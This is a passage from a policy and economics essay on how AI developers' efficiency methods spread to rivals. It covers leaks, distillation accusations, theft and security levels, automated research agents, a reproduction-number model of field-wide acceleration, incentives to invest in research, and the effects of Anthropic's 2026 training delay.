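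Leaks of this kind aren't inevitable. Situational Awareness points to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though an employee could give away the firm's whole advantage in an hour's conversation. AI developers could presumably protect their findings better than they do now, though unlike trading firms they employ researchers who expect to publish.

Products also reveal information. A customer can time how quickly a model writes, and a faster model is often a smaller one. Epoch AI used speed to infer that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. A rival learns from this that a small model can work well enough, but not how to train one. Price is a less reliable clue because a company may be selling at a loss.

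Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods, such as training a model to reason, are obvious from outside, while a subtle training trick may leave no sign. As the o1 case showed, an obvious success can start a race to reproduce it within months. Efficiency gains in serving are easier to spot than gains in training, because customers see how fast a finished model runs but not how many chip-hours it took to train.

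### Shared suppliers and software

A method can also spread through a software update. FlashAttention's developers published their paper and code in May 2022, and specialists could install the code straight away. In March 2023 the method became part of PyTorch, the most widely used library for building AI models. From then on, a company could get the efficiency gain even if nobody there had read the paper.

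This route works best for chip code and other methods that many customers need. Suppliers also learn from their largest customers. Anthropic worked with Amazon on the design of Trainium chips, so any improvement it suggested to the chip itself would reach Amazon's other customers once the next chip was built. Companies that sell training data to several developers can see what each one orders, which is a clue to what it is working on.

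### What distillation transfers

A developer can start training its own model on a rival's answers the day the rival's model goes on sale. This transfers behaviour, such as how the stronger model solves an equation or fixes a program, but not the training method. Suppose company A invents a form of attention that halves the cost of training and serving its models. Company B could get a better model by training on a million of A's answers, but it wouldn't learn about the new attention or run its models any faster. B would still save computing, because it would need less training and fewer experiments of its own to reach a given level of ability.

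Epoch AI estimates that this saving is severalfold, based on a few loosely comparable cases. DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers, and one with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time.

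The smallest of DeepSeek's distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, still scored 83.9% in mathematics but got only 33.8% on a set of hard science questions, less than half of R1's 71.5%. Epoch AI says developers probably still need large-scale training by trial and error to get a model that reasons well in many settings. Distillation gives them a better starting point for that training, but they have to build the training system themselves.

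### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. The table adds a rough estimate of how much text each developer collected, in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The estimate assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, the figure Epoch AI used for MiniMax.

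| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | Coding, tool use |

DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller models. On these figures, MiniMax collected over thirty times as many, so it could have improved its models considerably. DeepSeek collected less than half of the 4 billion, so the activity Anthropic detected probably explains little of DeepSeek's progress. However, Anthropic may have missed some activity, and Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

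The MiniMax case also shows how quickly distillation can begin. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and says MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Huang later denied that the gains in Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from distillation and credited the company's own methods. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that when a White House adviser then accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, a Moonshot employee replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days before K3's launch.

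The employee's argument makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot used earlier Claude models, or used Fable in the last stage of training. But according to 李, even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked K3 for other reasons, accepted that distillation couldn't explain its performance.

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet. An expert told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the accusation was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by Moonshot, Z.ai and others (VOA, *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). Most of the public evidence comes from the accusers, who have an interest in the outcome.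 Anthropic, for example, used its February findings to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

### How much distillation explains

Toner told the Senate in April that there is strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they keep up. She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese researchers, stolen files and people who change jobs.

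The American government made a stronger claim in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of six Chinese developers' strategy. The agencies may have had evidence that Toner lacked. However, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found widespread distillation but concluded that it can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

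Seeing how a developer fared after losing access to American models would help to settle the question. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mostly slow the updates developers make between flagship models, while losing chips would hold back the flagships themselves. But Chinese developers now face both limits, so the effects will be hard to separate.

The disagreement matters less for efficiency research than it seems to, because even if distillation explains most of a follower's test scores, the follower still has to learn the leader's training methods some other way.

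### Theft

A thief can take anything a company has written down. Toner lists three cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about TPU chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading American developers.

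No public evidence shows how much computing these thefts saved anyone. The courts can deter theft, but they can't restore a company's lead. Ding was convicted at least two years after he took the files, and at the sixfold annual rate, the computing needed for a given result falls 36-fold in two years.

A stolen method can be worth more than a stolen model, because the new owner can use the method in every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that this is true only for someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Large buyers have all three, so they would gain more than most from a rival's methods.

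### Why ideas are hard to guard

A leading model's parameters take up several terabytes, about ten billion times more than the few hundred bytes needed to write down an idea in a few sentences. A company can keep the parameters on a small number of servers and watch for large transfers. It can't do this with an idea that also exists in code, documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who works with it.

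Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. In general, a short idea is harder to protect than a complicated system, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who need to know the method. Their 20 experts worried most about leaks through people, including staff who reveal something by accident.

The study sets out five levels of security. Each adds to the one before and aims to stop a more capable opponent:

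| Level | Opponent | Examples of added protection | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers | Minimal |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal staff | Formal compartments, no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Networks cut off from the internet, two people to open the most sensitive work | Changes how the company operates |
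| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work, nobody in more than one top compartment | Severe |

The compartments hinder research because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. At level 5, someone working on a secret attention mechanism might not be allowed to know how a colleague had changed the training data, even if the two changes worked badly together.

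The study doesn't estimate how much slower research would be. Situational Awareness argues that a 10% slowdown would be worth accepting to keep secrets from China. If accepting this slowdown lengthened a follower's lag from one month to four, then at the sixfold rate the leader's methods would go from about 1.2 times as efficient as the follower's to about 1.7 times, even allowing for the leader's slower progress.

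The leader would also lose 1.2 months of progress a year to any rival that did its own research and accepted no such restrictions, leaving it three months behind that rival after two and a half years. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid strict security, even if all of them would benefit from adopting it together. The RAND experts disagreed over a similar trade-off. Those who wanted strict security accepted that it was burdensome, and those who worried about the burden accepted that the threat was real.

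### When agents do the research

AI agents can't take a job with a competitor, so a company can give every agent its best methods without worrying that the agent will take them elsewhere. Trammell observes that the agents presumably won't be tempted to leave and start rivals either, and cites growth models in which the absence of such departures greatly speeds up technological progress.

Automation could also reduce the number of people who know each method. Situational Awareness estimated in 2024 that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at the leading developers, but that only dozens at any one developer needed the details of a given breakthrough. Suppose 2% of the people who know a method move to a rival each year. If 2,000 people know it, one leaves about every nine days. If 50 know it, one leaves each year. If agents do so much of the work that only five people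 know it, one leaves every ten years.

But agents leave written records. A human researcher may remember a failed experiment without writing it up, whereas an agent's log can contain the idea, the code, the result and the reason for trying something else. Those logs would help a thief as much as they help new agents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn that a company's internal AI tools may show staff information from projects they aren't supposed to know about. Letting one assistant search all of a firm's code undoes much of the protection gained by dividing staff into compartments.

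Methods could also leak through the agents' training. If a developer trains a model on its internal code and then sells access to it, the model's output might reveal one of the developer's methods to a rival. The RAND framework includes controls on such training data from level 2 upwards. Nobody has shown publicly that an efficiency method has leaked this way, and it would be hard to prove, since a model might also produce a method that wasn't in its training data.

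Strict secrecy is especially difficult for companies that rent their agents, because Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on someone else's computers. A developer with a strong model of its own can run it inside a closed network, but a company that relies on Anthropic's or OpenAI's agents would have to switch to open-weight ones or accept weaker security.

Some automated gains may hardly spread. If agents make 500 small fixes to a company's code and each cuts computing by 0.1%, together they save about 39%. A rival with different chips that can use only 100 of the fixes saves less than 10%, and it has to test them to find out which 100 work. Meta's kernels for its own accelerators are a real example of gains tied to one company's chips.

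The rival could instead copy the way the company ran the search, which is much easier to describe than the results, and have its own agents look for fixes to its own code. The savings would then spread even if the code stayed secret, but the rival would have to repeat the search. This also suggests that duplication will be hard to avoid in low-level work, even among companies willing to share.

### Which routes matter most

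Nobody has measured how much each route carries, so any ranking is a judgement. For methods that save computing, the likely order at present is:

1. Papers and open-weight releases. They reach every large buyer at once with enough detail to use, and many of the best recent methods from Chinese developers have spread this way. They carry few of the leaders' newest findings.
2. Job changes and talk. These are probably the main way that unpublished methods move among the leading American developers, many of which hire from the same small group of people in the same city. This route is the one that automation is most likely to weaken.
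3. Shared software and suppliers. They spread chip code widely and cheaply, but only after someone has decided to release it. Rented agents could move this route up the list if suppliers' models pass on what they have learned.
4. Clues in products. They tell rivals where to look, which can be worth a lot after a breakthrough like o1, but the rivals still have to do the research.
5. Theft. It could carry a leader's best methods in full, and victims may not notice it, so its place here is the least certain. The known cases are few, and a large American company that used a competitor's stolen files would risk a ruinous lawsuit.
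6. Distillation. It would come much higher in a ranking of what helps followers match a leader's test scores, but it carries almost nothing about how the leader saves computing.

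## Whether exchange between rivals speeds up the whole field

When one company's finding reaches a rival, the rival can build on it, and some of what the rival learns may reach the first company. Progress could then speed up across the field even if no company could keep its own research accelerating alone. But companies that expect rivals to copy them within weeks have less reason to pay for research, which would slow everyone down.

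### A reproduction number for research

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. Above 1 the outbreak grows, and below 1 it dies out. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies the same idea to AI research. The number compares how much each improvement speeds up later research with how much harder it makes the next one to find:

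R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that boost that survives testing and reaches the company's next system, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could make research 2% more productive, half of that boost reaches the next system, and further progress becomes 1.25% harder. R is then 0.8, so each round of gains is a fifth smaller than the one before.

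A company can still progress quickly with R below 1 if it has enough people and chips. In the basic model, adding more of either speeds up research without changing R. A company with R above 1 won't accelerate forever, because research gets harder near the limits of current methods and R eventually falls back below 1.

### Two companies that learn from each other

Suppose companies A and B each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and an improvement at either one also produces 0.4 times as much improvement at the other. A makes a discovery worth 1 unit. The table shows the further gains from this discovery in each round of development.

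| Round | A, with no exchange | A, with exchange | B, with exchange | Both, with exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.46 |

Neither company would accelerate alone, because the effect of the discovery fades without exchange. With exchange, the pair has a reproduction number of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so the total effect grows by 10% each round.

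For a larger field, Burtsev puts these effects in a square table (a matrix), with a row for each company that gains and a column for each company the gain comes from. The field's reproduction number is the spectral radius of the matrix. This is the factor by which gains multiply each round once they have had time to circulate. For two companies that each have 0.7 on their own, it works out as

0.7 + √(effect of A on B × effect of B on A)

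Because the formula multiplies the two effects, exchange raises the pair's number only if it goes both ways. If B gains 0.4 from A but A gains nothing from B, the number is still 0.7. If A also gains 0.1 from B, it rises to 0.9. A follower that copies a leader can therefore catch up without making the field as a whole accelerate. For the field to accelerate, the leaders have to learn from each other or from their followers. Some findings reach the leaders through new staff and followers' papers, but nobody has measured how much these add to the leaders' research.

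Duplication also weakens the effect, because A's discovery doesn't help B if B has already made it. Two companies whose agents keep finding the same methods might have an effect of 0.1 on each other instead of 0.4, which would bring the pair down to 0.8.

In Burtsev's model, a delay in spreading findings limits how fast gains grow, but doesn't determine whether they grow. If every gain takes τ years to feed back into research, growth can't exceed ln(R)/τ a year, where R is the reproduction number. If R is 1.1, gains take at least 3.6 years to double with a six-month delay, but could double in 1.2 years with a two-month delay.

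### Closed, open and global competition

Burtsev simulates three versions of the field, each with three competitors. Capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods, with human-level AI (AGI) set at 0.5 and superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8. Without feedback, AI would reach the two thresholds in 24 and 96 years. Burtsev chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, so the dates are useful for comparing scenarios, not as forecasts.

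In the closed scenario, the leading company has a reproduction number of exactly 1 on its own, and companies learn little from each other. In the open scenario, every company's own reproduction number is below 1, but they learn a lot from each other. In the global competition scenario, rival blocs put more effort into research but exchange findings slowly and unevenly.

| | Closed competition | Open exchange | Global competition |
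|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Delay before a gain feeds back | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1.0 years |
| First competitor reaches AGI | 10.4 years | 9.8 years | 9.0 years |
| First competitor reaches ASI | 16.5 years | 12.6 years | 13.4 years |
| Time between the two | 6.1 years | 2.8 years | 4.4 years |

The field reaches ASI about four years earlier under open exchange than under closed competition, despite a fifth less research effort and a longer delay. The field reaches AGI first under global competition because that scenario starts with more effort, but open exchange then overtakes it.

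These results don't show that openness speeds up real research. Burtsev invented the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, including the strength of the exchange, which largely determines the results. The scenarios also differ in effort, delay and how much each company's research feeds back into itself, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of openness. A fairer test would change only the exchange and keep everything else the same. Anyone could run that test, since Burtsev has released the code, but the answer would still depend on made-up numbers until someone measures how much one company's findings improve another's research.

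### Who pays for research that everyone can use

Burtsev sets the amount of research in advance, but real companies may choose to do less if their rivals benefit too. When results take four months to spread, a $50 million programme at the company described earlier, with its $10 billion cluster, beats waiting for a rival's results if it saves at least 1.5% of the cluster's cost. When results take one month to spread, the programme has to save at least 6%.

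Suppose four such companies could all use a method that saves 3%, or $300 million a year each. If results spread in a month, finding the method first is worth only an extra $25 million, so each company would rather let another pay the $50 million for the research. Any of them would still be better off paying than going without the method, so they would probably all wait for a while before one of them paid. Cheap agents reduce this problem. If the research cost $5 million, finding a method that saved more than 0.6% would beat waiting, even with a one-month lag.

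Evidence from other industries suggests that companies do underinvest for this reason. The best-known estimates come from a 2013 study of American firms by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen. *Consistent specification testing under spatial dependence* (2021) explains that when one firm does research, others working on similar technology gain knowledge, but those selling similar products lose customers. The economists separated these effects by measuring how close each pair of firms was in technology and, separately, in the markets they served.

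One study estimated that research returned about 21% to the firm that paid for it and 55% to society as a whole, or 2.7 times as much. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) treats the sales that innovators take from rivals differently and puts the social return at 6.2 times the private one. By either estimate, firms would turn down many projects that were worth doing for society as a whole.

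The direction of this result probably carries over to AI, but the size may not. In most industries, many of the firms that learn from an innovator sell something else, so the innovator loses nothing when they benefit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use similar technology and sell to the same customers, so a leak helps a rival take business from the discoverer. That gives them more reason to keep secrets than the average firm in the study. But a company with a cluster worth billions can use a method across it as soon as the method works, whereas most firms have to turn a discovery into a product before they profit from it.

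Spillovers can also increase research by keeping rivals at similar technical levels. In 2005 Philippe Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied British industries and found that firms innovated most at moderate levels of competition. They reasoned that when firms are level, competition cuts their profits, so each has a strong reason to innovate to get ahead, but when one firm is far ahead, intense competition leaves the laggard little to gain from catching up. If so, exchange that keeps the leading AI developers within weeks of each other could make them do more research. But this effect depends on a new method giving its discoverer a temporary lead, which instant copying would remove. The study also measured innovation by patents in established industries, so it is a poor guide to AI developers, which are growing quickly and keep their best methods secret.

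Companies could avoid the free-riding problem by doing the research together. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) presents a theoretical model in which a firm that fails to make a discovery has some chance of getting access to its rival's. In the model, joint research always leads to more innovation than separate research when competition is weak, but when competition is stronger, it does so only if discoveries leak easily enough. AI developers compete intensely, so on this theory joint research is more likely to increase innovation in chip code, which spreads through shared software, than in training methods that they can keep secret for a year.

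Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further with a case in which sharing everything makes the field much slower. Three developers each decide how much computing to spend on research. Faster research gives a developer a better chance of commercial leadership but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three. When they compete, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats human experts at everything. If they all published every finding at once, nobody could get ahead, and each would still bear the full risk that its own research added. They would then slow to the pace that is best for the three together and take 69 months.

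That result depends on an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Under Gan's formula, taking 69 months would require each developer to cut research from half of its computing to less than a thousandth, which no company would do just because rivals were copying it. Halving the share of computing that goes to research adds only about four months to the 18, because the developers' clusters keep growing. If free-riding led companies to cut their research by a tenth or a quarter, the delay would be shorter still, and useful exchange could easily make up for it.

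### Has the field sped up?

If exchange between rivals were speeding up the whole field, AI capabilities should be improving faster than before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of capability. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data in each series and tested how well they predicted the next six months. On three measures, including Epoch AI's own index and METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, a pair of straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

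The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code without outside tools, which developers haven't trained models for much. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might miss a real change. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

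The acceleration began with a method that OpenAI's rivals soon adopted, building their own reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI's conclusions also held when it counted all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, not just the record-setting ones. This is consistent with one discovery speeding up every developer, but it doesn't show that they then sped each other up further by exchanging later findings. The developers were also spending far more on computing, and the leading ones were publishing less, so open publication can't have been the main cause.

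METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at public discoveries in August and found very different trends by subject. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 flaws by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. Mathematics had probably sped up too, and the case for that grew stronger a month later, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. But METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, the subject closest to efficiency research.

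METR tracked seven optimisation problems, including the NanoGPT speedrun and a similar contest in image recognition. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a faster pace. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and planning problems, sped up by 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in its four releases from 2022 to 2025. METR found this puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system set new records on all five optimisation problems they tried.

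Several of these projects are about as open as research can be. Anyone can read the code behind a NanoGPT record and build on it the same day. If exchange alone were enough to make a field accelerate, these projects should be accelerating. They are an imperfect test of Burtsev's model, though, because their results do little to help further research. A faster NanoGPT shortens the next experiment, but a stronger chess program barely helps its developers write a better one. Better AI can help with every later stage of AI research, so the same amount of exchange could have a larger effect among AI developers.

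The public record may also miss most of the relevant discoveries. METR thinks it plausible that developers are finding efficiency gains at an increasing rate and not disclosing them. Anthropic has limited how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps with work on leading language models, such as designing training infrastructure, so outsiders can't always use the best tools for this research. That restriction may slow exchange, because rivals can't pay to use some of Anthropic's research ability.

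### When one company slows down

One company's effect on the rest would be easier to see if that company stopped producing findings for a while. Its rivals should slow down after a delay if they depend on those findings, but hardly at all if they are making the same discoveries themselves. In the two-company example, B accelerates only because it learns from A. If A stops producing findings, B has only its own reproduction number of 0.7, and its gains start to fade.

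On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (WSOC-TV, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future AI more capable (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

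The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled both measures. In its model, the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Losing only two or three days to a six-week delay is weak evidence that rivals' work makes Anthropic's almost entirely redundant. The delay could have little effect even if Anthropic had no rivals. Anthropic delayed one large training run but carried on with smaller-scale research, which is where new methods come from, and chips set aside for the run could do experiments in the meantime. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, six weeks of research makes training about 23% more efficient, so the model that Anthropic starts in January could be better than the one it would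 have started in November.

The two to three days are also a model's output, not an observation. To learn about redundancy from the model, the group would have to run it with and without rivals and compare the results.

The waiting period has a larger modelled effect, even though it is shorter. If companies kept it up while AI took over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The longer wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the whole industry would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. On these estimates, progress depends much more on which model researchers are using than on the date of a particular training run. That is some reason to think a rival's research would speed up if the rival got access to Anthropic's best model sooner, but the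 estimates don't measure how much rivals learn from Anthropic's methods.

There is better evidence that followers depend on leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. It starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have 16 times as much computing power, which should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute thinks distillation lets followers close half of that gap. ChinaTalk adds that followers can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and can concentrate on methods that the leaders have already shown to work.

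If this is right, Chinese developers would slow down when American ones did. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues the same, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. However, the estimate covers what followers gain from all the American leaders together. If only Anthropic slowed down, Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI and Google. ChinaTalk also thinks far more innovations pass from American developers to Chinese ones than the other way, and a mostly one-way flow does more to keep followers close than to speed up the whole field.

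Rivals might also slow down by choice. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its research to the level that would be best for all three, the others cut theirs too, but only part of the way. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change speed at any time and can see how capable the other's AI is. Both race if the risk of disaster is low, but if it is high, a company that gets ahead may stop until its rival or safety research catches up. This restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new models for a time before deploying them, because one can build a larger lead before the other reacts. So if OpenAI and Google keep up their pace this winter, they may not need Anthropic's findings, or they may simply have seen a chance to get ahead.
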